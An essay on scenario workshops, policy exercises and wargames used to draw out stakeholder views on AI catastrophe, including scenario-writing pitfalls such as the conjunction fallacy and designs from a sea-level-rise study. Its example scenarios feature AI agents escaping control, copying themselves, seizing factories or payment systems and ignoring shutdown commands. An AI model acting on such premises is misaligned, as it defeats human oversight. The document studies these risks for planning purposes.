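# Scenario workshops and wargames for drawing out stakeholder views on AI catastrophe risks

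## What these exercises are and what they try to find out

Scenario workshops and wargames are structured meetings in which people work through an imagined situation and say what they would do. Governments, research institutes, companies and campaigners now hold them on AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause harm on the scale of a national or global disaster. Because no such event has happened yet, the organisers write a fictional one, present it to stakeholders (anyone who would be affected by the event or have to respond to it, from ministers to ordinary residents) and record what they decide, fear and ask for. Drawing out beliefs, values or intentions through a structured procedure is called elicitation.

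In one such exercise, a dozen or so people play the American President's senior security advisers. A cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody can tell who did it. The players question a briefer, argue, and recommend a response. The game then jumps ahead a week, and the briefer reports that AI agents, programs that act on their own, carried out the attack, that no one controls them, and that they have started taking over factories. The players must advise the President again. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. A run is one complete playing with one set of participants.

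### The formats

Organisers loosely use half a dozen names for these meetings. RAND, for example, has called its own AI series both "games" and "exercises". What the participants do and who learns from whom are more reliable guides to the type of meeting than its name.

| Format | What participants do | Main flow of information |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario workshop | Discuss one or more described futures and say what should happen | Both ways |
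| Policy exercise | Propose policies in repeated rounds, while experts work out the consequences and return an updated scenario | Both ways |
| Simulation game | Hold roles, act under rules and face the results of each other's choices | Both ways in loosely ruled games; organisers to players in teaching games |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response to a crisis, usually within hours, without real equipment or forces | Mostly participants to organisers, who are looking for holes in a plan |
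| Wargame | Play out a conflict or rivalry in which their decisions move events | Both ways |
| Focus group | Discuss a moderator's questions, usually six to eight people at a time | Participants to organisers |

The idea of sorting exercises by information flow comes from Toth and Hizsnyik's *Managing the Inconceivable*, a methods paper for a European study of extreme sea-level rise. They describe policy exercises and free-form games (games with few rules and a starting scenario) as joint explorations in which organisers and participants exchange information in a balanced way. In teaching games, information flows from the designers to the players. In focus groups, it flows from the members to the moderator, who tries to learn as much as possible from them.

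Focus groups and policy exercises both produce useful results, but the results should be read differently. A focus group on AI catastrophe should yield something close to what its members already thought, if the moderator keeps the introduction short. Participants in a policy exercise receive expert material from the start, so the notes record what they think after absorbing it.

The boundaries between formats are not sharp. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a tabletop exercise as one in which a facilitator presents a scenario to a roomful of stakeholders and talks them through the questions it raises. If the scenario is a ransomware attack, for example, each team explains how it would respond. A tabletop exercise becomes a wargame when it adds opponents who react and a referee who rules on what happens. Intelligence Rising, in which rival teams compete over the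 development of AI, is closer to a wargame. A wargamer at the American Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also distinguishes wargames from command-post exercises with real ships and equipment, because many wargames rely heavily on abstraction.

Some of the confusion over names is deliberate. Toth and Hizsnyik found no published use of simulation games in studies of climate impacts, and suspected that researchers thought gaming too flippant for a serious subject. They advised local teams to choose whatever name their guests would accept, such as "strategic exercise".

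### Why a questionnaire may fall short

A questionnaire works well when people already hold an opinion on the subject, as with income tax, which most respondents have paid. But respondents asked whether the government should cut off the internet to stop a runaway AI must first imagine how far the AI has spread, who gets hurt when the network goes down, and whether the cut would work. Different people imagine different situations, and the survey combines their answers as though they had all considered the same one. Toth and Hizsnyik noticed a similar problem with very large climate shifts, which lay people place anywhere between science and science fiction.

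A written scenario gives all participants the same situation to respond to and lets organisers see what their answers depend on. Players in RAND's exercises leaned towards confronting China if China had launched the attack, and towards working with it if a rogue AI had. A single survey question about cooperation with China would have hidden this difference.

Other participants can also change the views a person gives. The economist Thomas Schelling, an early advocate of gaming, pointed out that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him. Another player can raise them. In all three regions of the sea-level study, the views people gave in individual interviews contrasted strongly with those expressed in the same project's group discussions. Toth and Hizsnyik do not establish why. Perhaps participants learned from each other, or perhaps they deferred to the confident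 ones. Either way, a person's first answer about an unprecedented event is weak evidence of the answer they would give after an afternoon's thought.

Surveys are still useful because they reach thousands of people and another team can repeat them. Toth and Hizsnyik, by contrast, call the difficulty of getting replicable results the biggest weakness of every participatory method. An organiser who wants to know what share of the public would accept an internet shutdown needs a survey, though a workshop beforehand would help them write the question.

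### Five things organisers may be after

Reports on these exercises often run together several kinds of finding that need different evidence.

*Perceptions* are how people understand the event, including what they think is happening, how bad they think it is, and whom they blame. Focus groups are the best way to study them, and participants need no special expertise because their perceptions are the data.

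*Values* are what people would give up to get something else. Whether to build shutdown switches into millions of networked products is partly an engineering question, but it is also a choice between security and civil rights, and players in two of RAND's runs treated it that way. Values show most clearly when a scenario makes people give something up for their choice, because almost everyone favours safety when it requires no sacrifice.

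*Likely decisions* are the choices a given person or office would make. The match between player and role matters a great deal for these. Toth and Hizsnyik recommend roles close to the participants' daily work, and suggest telling participants that they are playing their own successor some years in the future.

*Needs* are the capabilities and plans that people find they lack. The RAND team built its exercises around these, asking which issues players had to judge, which capabilities they wished for and which "playbooks" (plans prepared in advance) somebody should write. Needs are probably the easiest of the five to identify in a short exercise. When a player wants to use a tool and nobody knows whether it exists, the organisers learn of a possible need, even if the player's decision was unrealistic. They still have to check that the tool is missing and that it would work.

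*Forecasts* are statements about what will happen, and exercises are poor at producing them. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that is building an archive of wargame data, holds that wargames can explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a conflict or crisis. Exercises about AI catastrophe are poor at forecasting for an additional reason, which is that the organisers have already decided that the catastrophe occurs. Smith and colleagues set their scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead and told players what the AI had done, so the players' responses are not evidence about whether AI will do it.

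### Bartels's four types of policy game

Games can also be sorted by the kind of knowledge they produce. Elizabeth Bartels, a co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, identified four such types in her 2020 dissertation on games for national security policy.

A *system exploration* game is for problems whose parts nobody has yet laid out. The designer gathers people who each know one part and observes how the parts connect. The game produces a map of which actors matter, what depends on what, and where experts disagree. RAND's AI exercises fit this category by their stated rationale. Smith and colleagues chose gaming because the important factors in an AI crisis, and how they relate, are still unclear.

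In an *alternative conditions* game, players face the same decision under different circumstances. For example, the organisers might tell half the groups that a foreign state launched the attack and the other half that an AI did. This type of game is the closest to an experiment, and it can provide evidence that a particular condition changes what people choose. It is also the most demanding type, because the organisers need enough runs and must keep everything else the same. Smith and colleagues made small changes to their scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible in an exploratory exercise but would make it harder to tell whether the condition being tested caused a difference in choices.

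In an *innovation* game, the players try to come up with responses that nobody has proposed before. The game produces a list of options, and later work has to determine whether they are any good.

An *evaluation* game tests an existing plan against a standard. Many corporate tabletop exercises are of this type, or ought to be. One security researcher told Hurley that teams without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Failure in an evaluation game is more informative than success, because it shows a place where the plan can break, while success may only mean that the scenario missed the weak spot.

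Bartels gave would-be sponsors a simpler version in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016): broad questions tend to produce areas for further analysis, and focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. Neither is a tested conclusion, and most results of AI exercises so far are one or the other.

### The usual sequence

Whatever the label, the order of events is much the same.

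*Preparation* takes the most work. In *Policy Exercises*, Toth (1988) starts with a chair whom both scientists and policymakers respect and a coordinator who knows the method. They recruit a core group of seven to ten people, who work out which institutions make the real decisions, who influences them and whom to invite. The organisers interview the future participants, write the scenario, roles and rules, and decide how to record the session. Toth and Hizsnyik add a promise not to quote participants outside the room in a way that identifies them.

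The *briefing* comes next and covers introductions, the purpose of the day and the starting situation. Play then proceeds in *turns*, each a cycle of briefing, discussion and decision. In Toth's version, teams of policymakers submit their policies for the first period of the scenario. A control team of experts and analysts judges the consequences (a step gamers call adjudication) and revises the state of the world, which the policymakers then face in the next period. Toth divides a scenario into three to five periods.

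After the last turn, participants step out of their roles for the *debriefing*, where they interpret what happened and why. RAND's facilitators ask players to reconsider their opening advice in light of what they learned later. Some groups also backcast, which means working backwards from the crisis to the steps that might have averted it. Toth and Hizsnyik separate the debriefing from the *evaluation*, in which participants criticise the exercise itself, from the papers they received beforehand to the handling of the discussion. This separation is useful because a player who thought the scenario silly can say so in the evaluation, which helps analysts decide how much weight to give that player's choices.

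*Analysis* follows and often takes weeks. In a policy exercise, the participants also comment on the draft report. The exercises vary widely in scale. Toth's method can run through several periods of joint work, each with its own preparation and workshop, while RAND's AI exercises take two hours and require no preparation from the players, so that the team can repeat them with many different groups.

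### Where the method comes from

Military staffs have played wargames for centuries. The kind that led to AI exercises began at RAND in the mid-1950s, when the social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games in which teams of specialists played governments and referees ruled on their moves. These games had few rules and relied mostly on the players' knowledge of the countries they represented. The approach later spread well beyond defence. RAND Europe lists urban planning, drug policy, health and disaster response among the subjects of its "serious games".

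The policy exercise began at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Laxenburg, Austria, which in the 1980s was studying how economic development and the natural environment affect each other over 30 to 100 years. Its scientists had large models and expert committees, but found that neither got their knowledge to policymakers. Garry Brewer reviewed the available methods in 1986, judged that the project needed a new one, and sketched it based on free-form games. He saw the exercise as preparation for official decisions, with no power to make them, and considered it as much an art as a science. Toth and his colleagues turned the sketch into a working procedure, borrowing from negotiation analysis, computer modelling and social psychology.

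Toth wrote that such a procedure is called for when no single authority is in charge, many independent actors have conflicting interests, and factors outside anyone's control have a strong influence. In these situations, some of the science is solid but scattered, some is uncertain, and some is missing because no researcher realised that policymakers would need it. He had forests and climate in mind, but these conditions also describe AI policy rather well. Early uses included a United Nations project in which deputy ministers and state secretaries from Southeast Asia developed responses to climate change. Toth and Hizsnyik thought it succeeded partly because the organisers linked distant climate impacts to development plans the officials were already working on.

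### Who uses it on AI in 2026

RAND continued its series with seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. In them, China exploits American anger over AI and lost jobs, first with an influence campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* of 2026, the second report with that title, lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers among the players, all playing members of the President's top security committee. A law student playing a cabinet secretary may tell us a good deal about needs and perceptions, but her vote is weak evidence of what a real cabinet secretary would do.

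AI companies run exercises too. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out the public and political backlash to a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. Their planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would then move quickly to shut AI down. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

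Much of the rest of the story relies on unnamed insiders, and it gives no detail on roles, turns or records, so it is unclear which of the formats the companies use. The aim is clearer, since according to Curi the planning centres on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that Washington would turn to after a first disaster. The companies are stakeholders drawing out their own views for their own use, and outsiders do not see the results.

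## Writing a catastrophe scenario that people can reason about

Participants can only react to the story in front of them, so its writer settles a good deal before anyone arrives.

Organisers first need to decide what question the scenario should help them answer. A government might want to know whether its ministers would shut down the country's data centres to stop a runaway AI, and what they would ask before deciding. The scenario has to give them that choice while both answers are still defensible. If the AI has already spread to millions of home computers, a shutdown is pointless, and the organisers learn nothing when the ministers refuse it.

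The next step is to write the causal path from the present to the disaster. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 and published its method in unusual detail. Its staff listed 25 factors that could change a major decision, such as where billions of dollars of investment go, and kept nine. They dropped factors that matter mainly because they affect another factor, such as a public backlash, and factors that mainly result from another, such as job losses. A crisis writer can apply the same test and cut one of any two details that only express the same underlying change.

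The harm should be severe enough that routine procedures fail, but a working government has to survive to make decisions. The opening attack in RAND's exercise kills 26 people. The Centre for Future Generations counts misuse of AI as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. That threshold works for sorting futures, but a crisis scenario needs to specify one of these harms and its size, because ministers facing a million deaths would discuss emergency powers, whereas a corrupted election would lead them to seek legal advice.

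Setting a scenario in the near future lets participants reason about institutions they know. A later date allows for more capable AI but requires guessing who will be in office. RAND set its scenario 12 to 18 months ahead. The Centre for Future Generations wrote year-by-year accounts running into the early 2030s, and had to revise its drafts to reflect new events before finishing them.

Finally, the writer divides the facts into those that players must accept and those they have to work out. In the data-centre example, players might have to accept the deaths and the failed first attempt at containment, but work out who the culprit is. The organisers should still decide privately who the culprit is, because players will ask for evidence and the answers have to be consistent. They also have to plan the order in which players receive those answers.

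### Why added detail makes a future seem likelier

A scenario needs some detail, because ministers cannot weigh a shutdown without knowing which hospitals would lose their computer systems. But detail also makes a story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

The standard evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), who tested in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* whether people follow the conjunction rule. The rule holds that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. Judging the pair to be more probable than one of its events is called the conjunction fallacy.

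In April 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second event is one way for the first to happen, yet it received the higher estimate. That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

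| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, and all three differences were statistically significant. Nobody saw both versions of a question, so respondents could not have taken "a flood" to mean "a flood without an earthquake". But Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to provoke the error, and the results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary planning.

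They also worked out when stating a motive or cause makes an event seem more likely. The explanation has to be reasonable, seem fairly likely on its own, and be something people would not have thought of themselves. Scenario writers look for these same qualities. A workshop story in which AI agents bring down the banks because a routine software update gave them each other's passwords is better than one in which the banks just fail, but the explanation that makes it better will probably also lead participants to overestimate how likely it is.

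Imagining an event can make it seem more likely even without explaining how it would happen, so leaving out the explanation would not remove the problem. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major end-of-season game, though the two groups' predictions of the team's overall record did not differ.

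Carroll compared two groups who had each imagined something, so his design does not show how much either group changed from its starting point. An election between two familiar candidates is also very different from an AI catastrophe. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* is closer to the rare events that interest us. It described two experiments with mock jurors and reported that jurors took the idea of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

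Working through a scenario probably makes participants think it more likely, and how much this matters depends on what the organisers ask. It does little harm if the question is what ministers should do now that the banks are down. It matters more when participants are asked how much to spend on preventing such a failure, because the answer depends directly on how likely they think the failure is.

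### A three-step catastrophe in numbers

Take a story with three steps and some invented probabilities for the next two years. An AI agent copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control (10%). If that happens, nobody removes the copies within a month (30%). If both of those happen, the copies disable a country's payment system (20%). The second and third figures are conditional, meaning that they assume the earlier steps have already occurred. The probability of the whole story is:

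0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%

A participant who has just read the story will find the last step the easiest to judge, because escaped copies that have been at large for a month might well bring down the payment system. The participant gives this step a 20% chance if the earlier steps have happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a conditional estimate like this acts as an anchor, pulling up the estimate for the whole chain. Suppose the participant puts the whole chain at 2%. Nobody is likely to notice a mistake, because 2% is below the 3% for the first two steps together (0.10 × 0.30), as the conjunction rule requires. But it is more than three times the 0.6% that the participant's own figures imply (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20).

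The payment system could also fail in other ways. Say there is a 2% chance that criminals using AI disable it and a 1% chance that a faulty AI system does so by accident. If the three routes are mutually exclusive, the total chance that AI disables the payment system is 3.6%, and the route in the story accounts for a sixth of that. A government that prepared only for escaped agents would be ready for only the least likely of the three.

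This arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. A sceptic who splits the story into ten steps and gives each a 50% chance arrives at about 0.1%. That result is a refutation only if each estimate is conditional on the steps before it and no other route leads to the same outcome.

### Whether several scenarios widen people's estimates

A possible remedy is to show people more than one future, but the results of two experiments from the 1990s seem to conflict on whether this works. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, which suggests lower confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked for forecasts over the next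 fifty years. Reading any scenario raised confidence, and two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with one.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence ratings separately from subjective uncertainty, which they took from the ranges people gave, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. So people may feel surer of a forecast without narrowing the range around it. Kuhn and Sniezek also had a control group, which Schoemaker did not. Across this literature, confidence tended to fall when people wrote their own scenarios and to rise when they read somebody else's. Catastrophe workshops nearly always give participants a finished story, so they more closely resemble the studies in which confidence rose.

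Both experiments used students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three workshops with freight executives, government planners and other specialists who were advising American transport agencies on real projects. The experts judged each project before the workshop. In the first two workshops, they judged it again after spending a morning on one randomly assigned scenario, and a third time after seeing all the scenarios.

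At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, experts changed 70% of their judgements between the first questionnaire and the last. Their average confidence moved only from 0.811 to 0.814, so comparing the averages alone would have hidden these changes. Working through a single scenario shifted experts' judgements towards what their group had found in it. When experts changed their judgement of a project that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For projects that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall.

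That effect is moderate, and part of it may come from the experts staying consistent with the votes they had cast on the same projects in their groups shortly before. There was also no control group. Still, the experts were experienced and were judging things they knew well, and half a day with one imagined future was enough to shift their judgments towards it.

### One detailed path or a contrasting set

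*AI 2027* is the best-known single-path scenario in this field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also runs a tabletop exercise, published it in April 2025. It follows one fictional American AI company, month by month for much of its length, and splits into two endings late in the story. A scenario like this helps people find out where they disagree, because readers who think the ending absurd can name the point at which the story stopped being credible and compare their answers. But it depends on hundreds of details all being right, so it should count as one illustration of a broad class of futures, even if each step seems plausible.

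Staff at the Centre for Future Generations turned their nine factors into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether one developer leads by at least a year. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. By examining answers in pairs and triplets, the team removed combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. The centre's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents these as five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. In one ending China invades Taiwan, in another progress stalls, and in a third AI systems try to consolidate power.

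Some evidence suggests that working through a set of scenarios can lead people to choose more flexible strategies. In the third workshop run by Phadnis and colleagues, 27 experts chose between investment strategies that ranged from fixed projects to flexible funds. They picked the least flexible strategy in 65% of cases before the workshop and in 50% after working through several scenarios. This shift is useful if policymakers might prepare for the wrong catastrophe, though the least flexible strategy was still the most common choice.

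Presenting scenarios as a set can also distort people's judgments. In two experiments on product demand and a stock index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that a second, opposing scenario made people's forecasts under the first one more extreme. A group that has just read about a peaceful plateau may judge the loss-of-control scenario to be worse than if they had read it alone.

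The ten endings also differ in too many ways for what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game. If one group reads *Hot War*, another reads *Loss of Control*, and they recommend different policies, nobody can tell which difference between the stories caused the disagreement. For most workshops, it is better to use one story, change only the culprit, and draw on the Centre's wider set for material.

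The Centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. The British government's science office likewise presents its scenarios for AI in 2030 as tools, not predictions. It is unclear how much such disclaimers help. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which people gave values for extreme outcomes. The answers of people asked for "plausible" values did not differ significantly from those of people asked for "probable" values. If the two words mean much the same to participants, calling a scenario "plausible" will not stop them from reading it as a forecast.

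### When participants reject the premise

Participants sometimes argue about whether a scenario could happen instead of reasoning about what would follow from it. Wargamers call this "fighting the scenario". For example, the organisers describe an AI that has taken over a payment system, a banker says that it could not happen, and the group spends forty minutes on whether it could.

People reject a scenario's premise for several reasons. They may know of a safeguard that the writer missed, or see that accepting the premise would mean admitting that their own department failed. The story may also require them to believe too much at once. Schoemaker found that when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, their estimated ranges could narrow, because they did not believe their own reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, which reports this finding, opens with the American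 Secretary of War rejecting Brigadier General Billy Mitchell's idea that aircraft could sink battleships with bombs. The Secretary said he would happily stand on the bridge while Mitchell tried.

People with strong prior views are more likely to reject a scenario. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand changed it 37% of the time after one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Phadnis and colleagues think these experts may have discounted a future that conflicted with the one they expected, although some may have been given a scenario that matched their expectations. The researchers suggest that scenarios for senior people need to be elaborate, with a careful argument for each step. This is sensible advice for overcoming disbelief, but following it means adding more of the causal detail that inflated the estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

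Designers have easier ways to handle objections to a scenario. They can show the draft to a hostile specialist a week before the session, and repair or remove any step the specialist attacks. They can begin with a crisis that everyone recognises and bring in the AI later, as RAND did. If people object to one mechanism, designers can leave it vague ("investigators do not yet know how the agents got in") or offer a second cause that leads to the same decision. During the session, a facilitator can write down an objection, ask the group to accept the premise until the break, and discuss the objection afterwards. These are rules of thumb, and none of the experiments above tested them.

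Organisers should record the objection either way. If three payment specialists independently say that the backup system would restore service within hours, the scenario probably contains a mistake, and decisions that depended on a week-long outage deserve little weight.

### How far the writer settles the outcome

A harder criticism to answer is that the exercise is circular. The writer decides that AI agents escaped, that the company hid it and that only a shutdown could work, and the participants then recommend stricter rules for AI companies and a shutdown plan. Campaigners and companies both have reasons to write scenarios that lead participants to the recommendations they favor.

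MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 study by Dubé-Rioux and Russo, who gave hospitality managers a diagram of the possible causes of a problem. When the researchers removed six of the twelve listed causes, very little of the probability that belonged to those six moved to the "all other" category, though it should have. Workshop participants will likewise tend to forget the causes that the scenario writer left out.

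The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out of its AI scenarios any future in which powerful AI models are free for anyone to download and no large-scale misuse follows. Its staff say they wanted a manageable number of scenarios and found the misuse cases more relevant to policy, though they did not think the omitted combination unlikely. That is a fair choice for a planning document, but a workshop that used only these scenarios to ask whether governments should restrict downloadable models would show participants none of the futures in which restriction is unnecessary.

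The method is still useful despite this criticism, because a scenario fixes only some of the answers. Whatever the writer has stipulated cannot count as a finding. If the company hides the escape in the scenario, participants' distrust of the company comes from the script. But participants still choose whom to call first and what to refuse to do, and they bring their own beliefs about which powers they have.

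Scenarios are most useful when they offer several possible causes of the catastrophe. Organizers can give each group a different cause, or give one group two or three possible explanations and ask what evidence would distinguish them. If participants make the same recommendation for every cause, the writer's choice of cause did not produce it.

In one British government scenario, quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, AI systems "have concealed goals to resist control and gain influence". That wording suits officials who are stress-testing a plan against that threat. An organiser who wants to learn how people interpret a crisis should instead describe what an observer would see, for instance that the systems ignored three shutdown commands and that engineers disagree about why.

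Outside review can catch assumptions that the writer no longer notices. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts, excluding people with direct industry affiliations. In the drafts, an AI arms race ended in open conflict. Reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, and the final version has both endings. But the panel included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, so any agreement between the two projects is not independent. Many of the other panelists also work on advanced AI and its risks. A panel for a catastrophe scenario should include a few people who find the catastrophe far-fetched, since they have the most reason to look for weak steps in the scenario.

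Organisers who also want probabilities should collect them separately from the story, either before participants read it or from people who won't read it. The wording of the questions affects how many errors people make. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate was 31% when students also had to estimate how many men were over 55, 25% when the questions asked for numbers out of 100 men, and 11% with both changes. Haran, Moore and Morewedge reduced a different error, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, by dividing the whole range of possible answers into intervals and asking for the probability of each one.

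For the payment-system story, this means asking about each of the three steps, the other routes to the same failure, and the chance that no such failure happens. The improvement will probably be smaller than in the health survey, because students can picture 100 men and count the older ones, but there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes to count.

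## Ordering time and information: four designs from a study of extreme sea-level rise

Organisers need to decide when participants learn each part of a scenario and how many imagined years pass between decisions. The researchers in Atlantis, the European sea-level study mentioned earlier, had to decide both for a disaster that nobody had experienced. They asked people in the Thames estuary, the Rhône delta and the Netherlands what they would do if the West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapsed and the sea rose by 5 to 6 metres. Toth and Hizsnyik drew up four designs for the sessions.

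In the scenario, the ice sheet starts to collapse soon after 2030 and the sea rises by about 5 centimetres a year until 2130. The aim, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, was to study adaptation to an "imaginable worst case". Lonsdale, Downing and colleagues (2008), in *Plausible responses to the threat of rapid sea-level rise in the Thames*, say that a rise over three or four centuries would be more plausible, but that stakeholders would be unlikely to debate decisions about events so far away, so the scenario uses a faster rise.

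Timing matters in this scenario because nobody can stop the sea-level rise once it starts, however early the warning. Toth and Hizsnyik compare the rise to an asteroid on course for the Earth. People can defend the land with dikes or leave it. Both take decades, and a region that has spent twenty years on one cannot cheaply switch to the other.

### The ticking clock

In the first design, participants form a Regional Management Board that has to plan for the region while a clock runs, with three hours of workshop time representing seventy years.

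| Minutes into the session | Scenario year | What the board does | Minutes per scenario year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2030 | Hears the first news and starts a plan to 2035 | – |
| 60 | 2035 | Submits it and starts a plan to 2045 | 12 |
| 90 | 2045 | Submits it and starts a plan to 2055 | 3 |
| 120 | 2055 | Submits it and starts a plan to 2070 | 3 |
| 150 | 2070 | Submits it and starts a plan to 2100 | 2 |
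| 180 | 2100 | Submits the final plan | 1 |

The control team judges the plans as they come in and sends back news about the sea and the region. Toth and Hizsnyik gave the first five years a full hour so that people could get used to the situation.

The clock makes participants notice how long things take. If a board spends its first ninety minutes commissioning studies, fifteen simulated years pass, and it may find that it no longer has time to build the dike it wanted.

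However, a real board would have had fifteen years for those studies. If the players fail to decide by 2045, it may be because they had to rush the discussion into ninety minutes, so the result is weak evidence about whether real institutions would act in time. It is better evidence about which tasks people start first. The final thirty years also get only thirty minutes, which leaves little time to think about long-term consequences. Toth and Hizsnyik warn that the design puts a lot of pressure on participants who are new to such exercises. If the newcomers fall silent, the plan will mostly reflect the views of experienced participants.

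### Backcasting from 2130

In a backcasting session, participants first learn how much land the sea would cover by 2130 and what stands on that land today. They then imagine themselves in 2030, when the first reports of a possible collapse appear. A short "connecting scenario" describes the years between today and 2030.

Participants first agree on a strategy, such as total retreat, partial retreat or full protection, and decide what it would mean for the region in 2130. They then work backwards to 2030, listing what has to be complete by 2100, 2070 and 2045. At each step they say who has to act, by what date, and with what money, technology and institutions.

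This exposes deadlines that people working forward in time can easily miss. Suppose the strategy is to protect London with a new barrier further down the estuary. Britain decided to build the present Thames Barrier after a flood in 1953, and it opened in 1981, according to Lonsdale and colleagues. In their scenario, London's defences weaken until, by 2070, they can withstand only floods up to the size expected once in a hundred years. If the new barrier also took 28 years and had to be ready by 2070, the government would need to commit to it by 2042. Engineers might build faster in an emergency, but participants need to know the date before they can debate that.

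Backcasting is much less useful for showing what could go wrong. The participants know from the start that the ice will collapse, so they never have to justify spending billions on a threat that may not arrive. They also choose the steps that lead to their goal, so setbacks such as lost elections or failed projects appear only if someone raises them. The finished chain of steps will probably look more achievable than it is, because added detail makes a scenario seem more likely.

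The session can also stall at the first step if the group cannot agree on a strategy. In a variant from Toth and Hizsnyik that avoids this, organisers hold several shorter sessions and assign a strategy to each. Participants might work out how to protect the region with dikes in one session, and how to retreat with the smallest losses in another.

### Classic turns and branch exploration

The "classic" design adds dates to the sequence of turns that Toth developed for policy exercises. Participants start from a scenario for 2030 that includes the best projections then available, and plan in four moves, ending in 2050, 2070, 2100 and 2130. The control team's updates can include new scientific findings. A shorter version has three moves, ending in 2050, 2080 and 2130.

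Of the four designs, this one best shows people the effects of their own earlier choices under uncertainty. A group that put off building in 2030 has to deal in 2050 with the sea-level rise it did not prepare for. But those effects are the control team's opinion, so a report that the dikes have failed means only that an expert on that team thought they would. The design therefore depends heavily on who is on the control team, and Toth and Hizsnyik note that the same experts would often be just as useful as players.

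The group also sees only one course of events. If it chose dikes in 2030 by a narrow margin, the rest of the exercise is about dikes, and a reader of the final report could conclude that nobody considered retreat.

Branch exploration is meant to correct this. After the last move, participants and the control team go back through the scenario and list the points at which they seriously considered more than one option. They rank these points by how much a different choice would have changed later events. Then, as time allows, they discuss the top three to six, covering whether the alternative was feasible, what it would have led to, and what decisions would have come next.

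The list of close calls is useful even if the group never gets through it, because it separates firm preferences from choices that were nearly even. The discussion of what would have happened is less reliable, because it takes place late in the day and the group has spent hours on one path and only minutes on the other.

### Playing the same decades again

Toth and Hizsnyik call their last design "over and over again". Participants develop a strategy for the first 20 to 25 years after 2030, and the control team assesses it and asks about anything unclear. Everyone then returns to 2030 in the same scenario and uses what they have learned to make a better plan. They do this three times.

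The argument for staying in one period is that the cost of changing course rises steeply as money goes into one strategy, so the choices of the first decades matter most. In a variant, each group of three to five people writes a plan. The groups criticise one another's plans in a full meeting, then regroup to work on unsettled issues. This variant is easier to staff because the full meeting can replace the control team.

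Replay suits a group that wants a good plan. It is a poor guide to what people would do in a real emergency, because by the third round participants know things that nobody in 2030 could know. The first round is therefore better evidence of likely decisions, and the third of what a well-informed group would recommend. Participants also never see what happens after about 2055, so a plan that leaves its burdens to the next generation can look excellent. If the same control team comments on every round, the plans may drift towards what that team prefers.

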